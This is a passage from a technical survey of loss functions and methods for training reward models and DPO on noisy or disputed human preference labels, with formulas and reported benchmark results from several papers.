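| Unbiased loss, flip rate 10% | 1.95 | infinite, and the loss has no lower bound |

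The identity L(-D) = L(D) + D explains most of this table. Substituting it into the two formulas gives

smoothed loss = L(D) + epsilon × D

unbiased loss = L(D) - epsilon/(1 - 2 × epsilon) × D

Smoothing adds a multiple of the margin in favour of the labelled response to the loss, whereas the unbiased loss subtracts one. With smoothing at 0.05, the best margin for unanimous labels is log 19, or 2.94, however many labels there are. A squared-reward penalty applied to every label also gives a best margin that doesn't depend on the number of labels. With the unbiased loss and a flip rate of 10%, the subtracted term is 0.125 per unit of margin. Once L(D) is close to zero, the loss on each label keeps falling by about that much per unit of margin for as long as training continues. At the same flip rate, the error likelihood's loss levels off at 0.105 per label, but it is also lowest at an infinite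 margin.

Correcting for noise can turn a finite estimate into an infinite one. If A wins nine of ten comparisons, the plain estimate is log 9, or 2.20. With a flip rate of 10%, however, A's expected share of the labels reaches 90% only if A is always truly preferred, so the corrected estimate is infinite. If the true preference for A is 87.5%, ten labels with 10% flips make the corrected estimate infinite 38% of the time (nine or more wins) and the plain estimate infinite only 11% of the time (ten wins).

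A noise correction therefore does not replace a penalty on size. Christiano and colleagues used both a correction and a squared penalty on the network's weights. If the penalty is D²/2, as in the earlier examples with lambda at 1, the error likelihood with a 10% flip rate gives a margin of 0.93 for eight wins in ten, against 0.90 without the correction. For ten wins in ten, it lowers the margin from 1.63 to 1.54, because a label that might be wrong carries less information and the penalty therefore has more influence. The unbiased loss instead raises the margin from 1.63 to about 2.2, so the two corrections no longer agree once the labels are unanimous.

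### How much weight a wrong label gets

The remedies also change the large weight that the plain loss gives to a reversed label. The weight is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows, and a negative weight means training reduces the margin. The next table shows the weight under each loss at three margins, with epsilon at 0.1.

| Loss | Margin of -5 | Margin of 0 | Margin of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
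| Plain | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
| Smoothing | 0.893 | 0.400 | -0.093 |
| Error likelihood | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.006 |
| Unbiased | 1.118 | 0.625 | 0.132 |

A margin of -5 means that the current model gives the labelled preference a very low probability. The error likelihood gives such a pair almost no weight, since a flipped label is a much more likely explanation than such an improbable preference. The unbiased loss gives the pair more weight than the plain loss does, and when each pair has only one label, it relies on similar, correctly labelled pairs to cancel the damage from a wrong label. Random flips also give the unbiased loss a variance of epsilon × (1 - epsilon) × D²/(1 - 2 × epsilon)², which grows with the size of the margin D. At a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 10, the standard deviation is 3.75.

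The error likelihood has a different weakness. It is not convex in D, so training can converge to a poor solution even when the reward model is linear. If the model is confidently wrong about a kind of response early in training, the correct labels that would fix this get very little weight.

### Guessing the flip rate wrongly

In practice nobody knows the flip rate exactly. Suppose the true preference for A is 87.5%, the true flip rate is 10%, and there are enough labels to establish that 80% of them favour A. If the assumed flip rate is epsilon, the corrected odds in favour of A are (0.8 - epsilon)/(0.2 - epsilon).

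| Assumed flip rate | Corrected odds | Margin | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80.0% |
| 5% | 5 to 1 | 1.61 | 83.3% |
| 10% (correct) | 7 to 1 | 1.95 | 87.5% |
| 15% | 13 to 1 | 2.56 | 92.9% |
| 20% | no finite value | infinite | 100% |

Underestimating the rate of wrong labels leaves some of the distortion in place, while overestimating it exaggerates the margin, and that error grows quickly. A cautious developer should therefore prefer a low estimate.

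Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the opposite conclusion. They propose the loss -log[(e^D + a)/(e^D + 1)], where a = epsilon/(1 - epsilon), and prove that it still has the right solution if epsilon, the assumed flip rate, is too high. This loss is new only in form, since it differs from the error likelihood by a constant. The proof assumes that everyone agrees on which response in each pair is better. The correct margin is then infinite, and so is the estimate when the assumed flip rate is too high. If 87.5% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, assuming a rate of 20% still puts the responses in the right order, but the estimated margin is infinite instead of about 1.95.

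The labels on a single pair cannot determine the flip rate, because a preference of 80% with no flips and one of 87.5% with 10% flips produce the same distribution of labels. Repeated labels on a clear-cut pair do give an upper limit. If 970 of 1,000 labellers agree, a uniform flip rate cannot be much above 3%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their theory and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice.

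### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses make the flip rate unnecessary for learning the order of responses. A loss l is symmetric if l(D) + l(-D) equals a constant K for every margin. Its average over random flips is then

(1 - epsilon) × l(D) + epsilon × l(-D) = (1 - 2 × epsilon) × l(D) + epsilon × K

A loss is symmetric if its values at D and -D add up to a constant. With a symmetric loss, flipping labels at random only rescales the expected loss and adds a constant, so the same reward function minimises it. One example is the sigmoid loss, s(-D), which is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. Another is the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of -1 to 0 at a margin of 1 and is flat elsewhere. The plain loss is not symmetric, because L(D) + L(-D) grows with the size of the margin.

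*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetric losses in a variant of DPO called symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO). The proof that SymPO improves on the starting model has two steps. First, with unlimited data, minimising any of the usual symmetric losses gives a rank-preserving reward, meaning one that orders responses as the true reward does. This requires that most people prefer the response with the higher true reward and that every pair has some chance of being compared. Second, the best policy under the KL penalty for a rank-preserving reward has a higher average true reward than the starting model, because it reweights the starting model's responses by exp(r/beta), which is larger for better responses.

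The second step guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. A reward function that scores three responses 0, 0.001 and 0.002 can rank them correctly and still leave the policy almost unchanged. Symmetric losses also discard the strength of preferences. For eight wins in ten, the total sigmoid loss is 8 × s(-D) + 2 × s(D), or 8 - 6 × s(D), which keeps falling as the margin D grows. Any majority, even 51 labels in 100, gives an infinite margin. A symmetric loss therefore needs a limit on the margin even more than the plain loss does.

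Nishimori and colleagues also argue that their result covers one-sided errors, because swapping the two responses reverses the label, so different flip rates for the two positions average out to a single rate. This works for a labeller who favours the response on the left, if responses appear on each side at random. They also apply the argument to a labeller who favours GPT-4's responses over an older model's, but there it can fail. Suppose that 40% of people prefer GPT-4's response and that the labeller reverses 40% of the labels that should go to the other model. GPT-4 then gets 64% of the labels, which reverses the majority, and no choice of loss can recover the true majority from these labels.

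In the first experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit, and its reward was the digit's value. A network learned from 10,000 pairs of these images. With 20% of the labels flipped, the network trained with the plain loss ordered 73.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 85.6% for the sigmoid loss and 86.8% for the ramp loss. Training lasted 100 epochs, long enough for the network to memorise wrong labels, so the gap would probably be smaller for a reward model trained for one epoch.

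Nishimori and colleagues found smaller gains when they fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.2 3B for one epoch on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's responses with reference responses. As the share of labels the researchers flipped rose from zero to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 60.3% to 55.5%, and the sigmoid loss's fell from 63.3% to 60.7%. The unbiased loss ended at 55.2%, no better than DPO, although they had given it the rate of added flips. That rate may have been too low, because some of the original labels were already wrong. If 25% of the labels are wrong to begin with, flipping 20% of all labels at random makes 35% wrong.

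The published version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), describes SymPO's performance under high noise as "competitive or higher" compared with existing robust methods.

### Tests of the corrections on reward models

The error likelihood and the sigmoid loss can be similar. Wang and colleagues' loss can be written as -log[1 - (1 - a) × s(-D)]. When a is near 1, this is approximately (1 - a) × s(-D), a multiple of the sigmoid loss. They recommend setting a to 0.8, which assumes that 44% of labels are flipped. At that setting, any pair on which more than 56% of labels agree gets an infinite margin, so training mainly recovers which response is preferred, rather than how strongly.

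The experiments used reward models trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 1.7B on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and on Reddit summaries. Each reward model chose the best of 20 responses from a fine-tuned language model, and GPT-5 compared that choice with the language model's default response. The table shows win rates averaged over both starting models and both datasets.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
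|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Unbiased | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Error likelihood | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

Smoothing hardly differs from the plain loss until 40% of the labels are flipped, and the unbiased loss helps only when there are added flips. The error likelihood does best throughout, probably because it gives low weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. Training lasted three epochs, long enough for a network to start memorising wrong labels. The comparison is not perfectly matched, however, because Wang and colleagues tried flip rates of 10%, 20% and 40% for smoothing and the unbiased loss, but values of *a* equivalent to 29%, 38% and 44% for their own method.

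The error likelihood also improved results for 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback without added flips, raising the win rate from 68.9% to 72.5% for Llama 3.1 and from 54.3% to 64.6% for Qwen3. The unbiased loss lowered it to 63.6% for Llama but raised it to 63.9% for Qwen. Smoothing was worse than the plain loss for both.

### How much data the flips cost

Even a perfect correction cannot restore the information that flips destroy. If a label counts as +1 for A and -1 for B, uniform flipping multiplies its average by 1 - 2 × epsilon, while the random variation around that average does not shrink. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their method. The true reward that the trained policy gives up, compared with the best policy, is at most of order

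1/(1 - 2 × epsilon) × √(d/n)

for n pairs and d parameters. The proof assumes that the log-probabilities are linear in known features and that the starting model's responses cover those features well. Keeping the bound fixed takes 1/(1 - 2 × epsilon)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

The same factor appears without a correction for the flips. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and a hinge loss after a limited number of training steps. In its model, prompts form two clusters on a sphere, each with a different one-word preferred answer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new prompts stays close to zero up to a flip rate just short of 50%, and that threshold approaches 50% as the dataset grows. For looser clusters, the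 number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 - 2 × epsilon)².

Im and Li tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on statements that express a particular attitude, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. They measured separation as the distance between the average features of positive and negative statements. This distance was 18.3 for statements about willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy stayed high up to a higher flip rate on the first set. The instruction-tuned version separated both sets more widely and was more robust to flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and was less robust.

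These results suggest that a developer with clear-cut data and a short training run may not need a correction. But choosing between two fixed answers to a statement is much easier than judging two long responses, so preference data for a chat model probably behave more like the loosely separated case.

### When errors come from close calls

Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, simulated this kind of error. They labelled pairs of responses with a gold reward model, making each label correct with probability s(b × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two gold rewards. Six values of b, from 0.5 to 10, produced between 5% and 38% wrong labels. They also varied the language model, dataset, number of labels and other settings, for a total of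 more than 12,000 runs.

Sun and colleagues compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a classification loss that ignores the pairing. The classifier takes one response at a time and predicts whether that response won its comparison, and its log-odds serve as the reward. They trained small neural networks with both losses, and decision trees with the classification loss, on fixed features from a language model. To score each reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses and measured the gold reward of the response picked.

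When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, the Bradley-Terry models performed better than the classifiers. As the share of wrong labels increased, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they became the better models. In a separate test with b = 1 and between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, the classifiers consistently performed better.

This is surprising, because the Bradley-Terry model is correct at all six noise levels. It predicts a probability of s(b × gap) when the true rewards are b times the gold rewards. The classifiers' advantage therefore cannot come from modelling the errors better, and may reflect how easily each method overfits. The result also contrasts with Hong and colleagues' finding that pushing chosen rewards above zero and rejected ones below it made full language-model reward models worse. When one response beats another in eight of ten comparisons, the classifier gives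 them rewards of 1.386 and -1.386, which is twice the Bradley-Terry margin. The study cannot show whether the classifiers' margins would suit a policy trained with a KL penalty, because choosing the best of 500 responses depends only on their order.

Uniform-flip corrections would not suit these labels, since the error rate falls towards zero as the gap in reward widens. Sun and colleagues instead lowered the error rate itself by comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in reward. Their longer paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), calculates this effect for normally distributed rewards. Labellers get 67.5% of pairs right when b times the standard deviation of the rewards is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2.

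Comparisons across prompts gave better reward models in the experiments, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But the labels came from a gold reward model, which scores every response on one scale. A person may have no such scale for comparing an answer about tax with a poem.

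## Finding and discounting the comparisons most likely to be wrong

A single flip rate gives obvious and confusing choices the same chance of a wrong label. Real errors are probably concentrated in some pairs, so a reward model might do better if training gave those pairs less weight. But those pairs are hard to find, and when each pair has only one label, the main clue is how strongly that label contradicts the model's current scores.

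### An offset for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every pair its own offset, delta, inside the logistic function. In their method, R3M, the probability of the observed label is s(D + delta), so a positive offset can account for a label that the rewards alone make unlikely. An absolute-value penalty keeps most offsets at zero. The loss for one pair is

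-log s(D + delta) + lambda × |delta|

where lambda lies between 0 and 1. A negative offset never helps, because it makes the label less likely and adds to the penalty. For a positive offset, the derivative with respect to delta is

-(1 - s(D + delta)) + lambda

which is zero when s(D + delta) = 1 - lambda, or D + delta = log(1/lambda - 1). If D is already above this value, any offset adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so delta stays at zero. The best offset is therefore

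delta = max(log(1/lambda - 1) - D, 0)

The training program can compute this directly for each pair before updating the reward model, which adds almost no computation to training.

Substituting the best offset back into the loss removes delta altogether. Write c for the cutoff, log(1/lambda - 1). The loss is then

- -log s(D) if D is at least c
- -log(1 - lambda) + lambda × (c - D) if D is below c

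Above the cutoff, this is the plain loss. Below it, the loss is a straight line with slope -lambda, which is also the slope of the plain loss at the cutoff, so the two pieces join smoothly. A pair's weight in training is the smaller of 1 - s(D) and lambda. With lambda at 0.3, the cutoff is 0.85, and a pair with a margin of -3 has a weight of 0.30 instead of 0.95.

Peter Huber proposed a similar loss for ordinary regression in 1964. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of any single extreme observation. The same loss also results from giving each observation its own offset with an absolute-value penalty.

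R3M discounts suspect pairs less heavily than the likelihood that assumes uniform label flips. For a pair with a margin of -5, that likelihood reduces the weight to 0.05 at a flip rate of 10%, while R3M with lambda at 0.3 keeps it at 0.30. A wrong label therefore still does some harm under R3M, but a correct label that contradicts a mistaken model can still change the model's scores. R3M's loss is also convex in D, so a linear reward model cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

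A positive offset in R3M does not mean that a label is probably wrong. With lambda at 0.3, every pair whose label has a predicted probability below 70% gets a positive offset. This includes every pair at the start of training, when all the margins are near zero. R3M also does not limit large margins. If one response wins all ten comparisons with another, the estimated margin between them is still infinite.

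### What the recovery theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method can recover the true rewards when few labels are corrupted. In their model of corruption, k of the n pairs have a true offset other than zero, of any sign but limited size. With high probability,

average squared error in the margins + average squared error in the offsets ≤ C × (k + m)/n

where m is the number of state-action pairs, which for a language model means combinations of a prompt and a response. The first average is over the compared pairs. If k is no larger than m, the bound has the same order as it would with clean labels. If a fixed share of labels is corrupted, k/n stays constant and more data does not bring the bound to zero.

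The setting is tabular, so each response has its own free reward and similar responses share nothing. A dataset with one pair for each of n prompts then has m = 2n, and the bound does not shrink as n grows. Bukharin and colleagues say the result extends to rewards that are linear in known features, where the number of features would replace m. They also require the rewards to sum to zero and the sum of their squares to be below a fixed constant.

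More seriously, the theorem gives no reason to prefer R3M to maximum likelihood. It sets lambda to 1/n in a version of the loss that averages over pairs but sums the offsets. Multiplying that loss by n gives the per-pair form above with lambda equal to 1. Every offset is then zero, because the derivative of the plain loss never reaches 1 in magnitude. The estimator in the theorem is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood with a limit on the rewards, and the theorem shows that a few bounded corruptions do limited harm to it. Evidence for preferring R3M has to come from experiments with smaller values of lambda.

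### Robots trained on corrupted preferences

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. A program compared short clips of each robot's behaviour using the true reward and then corrupted the labels in one of three ways:

- random noise, in which the label follows a Bradley-Terry model and a higher temperature makes it more random
- short-sighted noise, in which the label favours the clip that does better towards its end, more so at a lower discount
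- clear-cut errors, in which the program reverses the labels of the pairs in each batch with the largest true differences

The researchers trained a small reward network on these labels and a policy on the network's rewards, with ten random seeds. The table gives the policy's return as a fraction of the return from training on the true reward.

| Robot | Corruption | Plain loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|---|
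| HalfCheetah | random, temperature 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | short-sighted, discount 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| HalfCheetah | clearest 25% reversed | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant | random, temperature 3 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Ant | short-sighted, discount 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Ant | clearest 25% reversed | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | random, temperature 2 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Hopper | short-sighted, discount 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
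| Hopper | clearest 25% reversed | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in every setting tested except HalfCheetah with only 6.25% of labels reversed, where it scored 0.90 against 0.94. The results vary so much between seeds that the standard deviation is often larger than the gap between the methods. The researchers also chose hyperparameters by the returns of the resulting policies, which favours a method with an extra hyperparameter to tune.

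R3M's gains under random noise are odd, because the plain loss is already correct for those labels, as it was in Sun and colleagues' simulations. Limiting the weight of surprising labels may help by reducing overfitting. Reversing the clearest quarter of the labels creates exactly the kind of error R3M was designed for, yet both methods mostly fail in that case.

### Estimating the chance that a label is wrong

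R3M doesn't model why labels go wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that errors follow a pattern and try to learn it. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the error likelihood with a separate flip rate, epsilon, for each pair. A logistic regression predicts epsilon from the responses' lengths, their log-probabilities under the policy and their rewards. The regression uses the average and absolute difference of each quantity across the two responses, so their order doesn't matter. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy, whose log-probabilities supply the rewards as in DPO.

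A pair's weight falls to zero when its estimated flip rate is 50%. Above 50% the weight is negative, so training treats the label as reversed, which none of the uniform corrections can do. At a margin of 0, for example, a flip rate of 10% gives a weight of 0.4 and a flip rate of 80% gives a weight of -0.3.

The ability to reverse labels also creates an ambiguity, because replacing s(D) with 1 - s(D) and epsilon with 1 - epsilon leaves the probability of every label unchanged. "Most people prefer A and few labels are wrong" therefore fits the data exactly as well as "most people prefer B and most labels are wrong". In practice, the starting point determines which explanation the model learns, so Xu and colleagues first train the flip model for a while using the policy's early predictions. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with this warm-up and between 77%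 and 85% without it.

Their theory does not resolve the ambiguity either. One theorem shows that the method finds the right preferences if the flip rates are correct, and another shows that it finds the right flip rates if the preferences are correct, but in practice the method has to estimate both at once.

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and measured how often its implicit reward ordered clean test pairs correctly.

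| Added flips | Plain DPO | Smoothing | Unbiased loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy, against 65.0% for plain DPO. Surprisingly, FA-DPO's accuracy rises as added flips increase from 10% to 40%, probably because of how the researchers chose which labels to flip. They used a logistic model on the same kinds of features as FA-DPO's flip model to give each pair a flip probability, then reversed the labels of pairs whose probability exceeded 80%. This reversed the labels of whole recognisable groups of pairs, so the flip model could learn to correct them. To make the test harder, the researchers let the flip model use only the length features, but the simulated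 flip probabilities were themselves closely related to length. The gain without added flips, from 68.2% to 73.1%, is better evidence that the method might help with ordinary data.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, look for unreliable people instead of unreliable kinds of pair. They assign each annotator a reliability eta, the probability that one of that person's labels is correct, and estimate it by expectation-maximisation, which alternates two steps. The first computes the probability w that each label is correct, given the current margin and the annotator's reliability:

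w = eta × s(D) / [eta × s(D) + (1 - eta) × s(-D)]

The second trains the policy on the loss w × L(D) + (1 - w) × L(-D), where L is the plain loss, and moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels. A label with a margin of -3 has a w of 0.31 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 0.83 if it is 0.99.

A pair's weight under this loss is w - s(D), which is 0.26 for the first annotator. The error likelihood with a flip rate of 10% gives exactly the same weight. For a single annotator, RE-PO is therefore the uniform correction with a flip rate estimated during training rather than set by the developer. Most of Cao and colleagues' experiments use this single-annotator form, because their main datasets do not record who labelled each pair. They used annotator identities only for MultiPref, whose training set has 227 annotators.

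Knowing who supplied each label makes unreliable labels easier to find. Someone who clicks at random will contradict the model on many unrelated pairs, which is much stronger evidence of error than one surprising label. Dawid and Skene estimated the error rates of individual observers in this way in 1979, and Chen and colleagues extended the approach to pairwise comparisons in 2013.

Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model already predicts the true preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust wrong labels. If the network memorises the labels, fitting every one with a large margin, every w approaches 1 and all annotators look perfectly reliable. To test the method, Cao and colleagues added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback, one for each simulated annotator.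 The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, which they had defined by agreement with GPT-4o.

### Dropping suspect labels

A simpler approach is to leave suspect pairs out of training. A model that drops the pairs with the highest loss from its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes, so *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) proposes collaborative reward modelling (CRM), in which two reward models select data for each other. Each model ranks the pairs in a batch by the margin it gives them and passes those with the highest margins to the other model, which trains on them. If the developer thinks that 20% of labels are wrong, each model passes on 80% of the batch. CRM also sorts the pairs from easy to hard across epochs to keep the two models at a similar level.

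Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B on three datasets. The table shows averages of five accuracy scores, two on held-out pairs from the training datasets and three on RewardBench.

| Method | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Unbiased loss | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| CRM | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

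CRM's effect on RewardBench accuracy varied by category. For models trained on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, CRM raised accuracy on reasoning from 72.5% to 86.2%, but lowered it on difficult chat questions from 44.1% to 34.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained mostly on labels that two similar models already agree with may learn little from cases where the more attractive response is the worse one. With only 20% of labels flipped, CRM scored slightly higher than the plain loss on these questions.

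The errors of two models trained on the same labels are also not independent. The models start from different random choices, so each may help detect the other's accidental errors, but they will share a mistake that many labels support.

SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, checks each label against similar examples. It works with single responses and not with pairs. Each response has a binary label, good or bad, and the reward model predicts that label. The method uses optimal transport, a way of matching two collections of items at the lowest total cost. Here it matches labelled responses with predictions, and the cost of matching response i with the prediction for response j is

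squared distance between the two responses' embeddings + loss of prediction j against label i

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so similar responses have embeddings close together. If a response is labelled "bad" but the model predicts "good" for it and for everything similar, the label has no good match among the model's predictions. Full transport would still have to match it, but SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a chosen share of the data and leaves out the labels with the worst matches. The best share in the experiments was roughly one minus the noise rate, so this method also needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

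Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when errors are as consistent as correct labels. If annotators regularly mark confident but false answers as good, those labels match their neighbours and a correct label looks like the outlier.

### Calibrating against a small clean set

In general, noisy feedback alone cannot identify a separate error rate for each example. The same research group's next method, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), therefore adds a small set of trusted labels, which a developer might get from experts or by asking several people about the same response. CleanRM is designed for single responses with binary feedback, such as clicks or likes, and leaves pairwise comparisons to future work.

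A small network predicts two error rates for each response: mu, the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and nu, the chance that a bad response gets a good one. With labels coded as 1 for good and 0 for bad, CleanRM corrects each label to

(label - nu)/(1 - mu - nu)

If mu is 0.2 and nu is 0.1, a good label becomes 1.29 and a bad label becomes -0.14. These values average to the correct label. A truly good response is labelled good 80% of the time, so its average is 0.8 × 1.29 - 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1 after rounding. CleanRM adjusts the predicted error rates to minimise the optimal-transport distance between the trusted set and the corrected labels taken together with the responses' embeddings. It then trains the reward model with a version of the unbiased loss that uses these individual rates.

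The main experiment left 5% of the training labels clean and added simulated errors to the rest, with a probability that varied between responses. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each method's predictions explain. A negative value means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
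|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | -0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Individual error rates account for much of the improvement, at least when the simulated errors vary in this way. TrainRef, the strongest competing method that also used the clean labels, scored 0.291, 0.470 and 0.771, so CleanRM's lead over it is modest. None of these scores measures how often a reward model ranks two responses to the same prompt correctly, so it is hard to say how much either method would improve a reward model for comparisons.

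### Errors, hard cases and minority views

A label with a margin of -3 has a loss of 3.05 whatever caused it, so the loss alone does not show why the labeller disagreed with the reward model. One labeller may have clicked on the wrong response by accident, and that label should count for less. Another may have noticed a subtle error that the reward model missed, which makes the label one of the most useful in the dataset. A third may prefer a short answer where most people like a long one, and that label should count like any other, so that the model learns how many people share that taste.

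Minority views are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. After leaving out pairs on which everybody reported a tie or only a slight preference, it found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It then examined samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely reasons for the disagreement, sometimes more than one per pair.

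| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes in the responses, not wrong labels. Annotators may overlook these mistakes or differ on how serious they are. Over 75% of the disagreements involved influences such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In one typical pair, both responses answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. The researchers had to use some judgement to classify the disagreements, and they agreed with one another only moderately well. Even so, most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in taste or interpretation rather than carelessness.

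The papers on CRM and RE-PO both cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are corrupted, which is close to the rate at which annotators disagree. An automatic label checker in the SelectiveRM paper flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP as potentially noisy, but only 4% of HelpSteer and 6% of UltraFeedback. The checker examined 321,600 examples from HH-RLHF, whose training set has about half as many pairs, which suggests that it treated the two responses in each pair as separate examples. If so, a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled, and the flagged share would be a poor measure of human error.

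The methods also distort preferences when they treat real disagreement as error. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B and every label is correct. R3M with lambda at 0.3 limits the weight of each dissenting label, so the fitted model predicts that 92.5% of people prefer A. With the same lambda, a 60% majority would become a prediction of 80%. For the 80% majority, the error likelihood with a flip rate of 10% predicts 87.5%. Dropping the 20% of labels with the lowest margins removes every label favouring B, so A's margin has no finite estimate. A policy trained on these rewards would favour the majority's choice more strongly than people's preferences justify.

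If the true flip rate is known, a method can at least get the proportions of genuine minority choices and errors right. For example, if the reward model is correct and 2% of labels are reversed at random, about 71% of the labels that contradict a margin of 3 are genuine minority choices and 29% are errors. With a flip rate of 10%, only 31% are genuine. RE-PO uses this calculation to obtain the probability w, but the result depends heavily on the flip rate, which is hard to estimate when each pair has only one label.

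More evidence about the labels has to come from outside the loss, and the methods differ in how much of it they use.

| Method | What makes a label suspect | Outside information |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | a low margin | none |
| FA-DPO | length, probability and reward of the responses | none, apart from the choice of features |
| RE-PO | a low margin and the annotator's other labels | annotator identities, where available |
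| CRM | a low margin under a second model | an estimate of the noise rate |
| SelectiveRM | disagreement with predictions for similar responses | embeddings from an existing reward model, and an estimate of the noise rate |
| CleanRM | an estimated error rate for each response | trusted labels, and embeddings from an existing reward model |

The SelectiveRM and CleanRM experiments use embeddings from a reward model already trained on preference data, so the embeddings carry information about what people like as well as which texts are similar. Annotator identities are useful but do not distinguish carelessness from taste, since RE-PO would treat a person who consistently prefers short answers as unreliable if most others prefer long ones. Trusted labels help to find hard cases when the person supplying them can check the facts, but on a question of taste, treating one person's label as clean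 only gives that person's preference priority over other people's.

In one example from the CRM paper, the prompt asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the labeller preferred an answer with practical suggestions to a refusal. The paper presents the pair as one that may contradict human values. However, a labeller asked to choose the more helpful response might have made that choice deliberately, and the low probability the model gives the label doesn't show which instruction the labeller was following.

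Asking again is the most direct way to tell a mistake from an unusual preference. An accidental click is unlikely to recur when the same person sees the pair a second time, but a real preference should. If several other people label the pair, a minority preference should also reappear at a fairly steady rate. Developers cannot afford to relabel every pair, but they could use the methods above to choose which ones to send back. If a suspect label turns out to be right, sending the pair back does less harm than discounting it.

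When a pair has several labels, a developer can also model the disagreement between annotators instead of discounting it. The usual practice of training on the majority label hides that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model this way to predict HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its rewards for the two responses was 1.34 on pairs that sharply divided annotators, not much below the 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed. The researchers then trained models that use every annotator's label and predict a distribution of rewards for each response. These models were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

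## Scaling each comparison by how strong the preference is

A preference label records which response a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it. With one label per pair, the plain loss treats a narrow choice in the same way as an obvious one. Some developers ask labellers to rate the strength of each preference, and others estimate it with separate models. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, try to do without either by learning a separate scale for each pair. (This is not the team that proposed BSR.)

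### Deriving the adaptive loss

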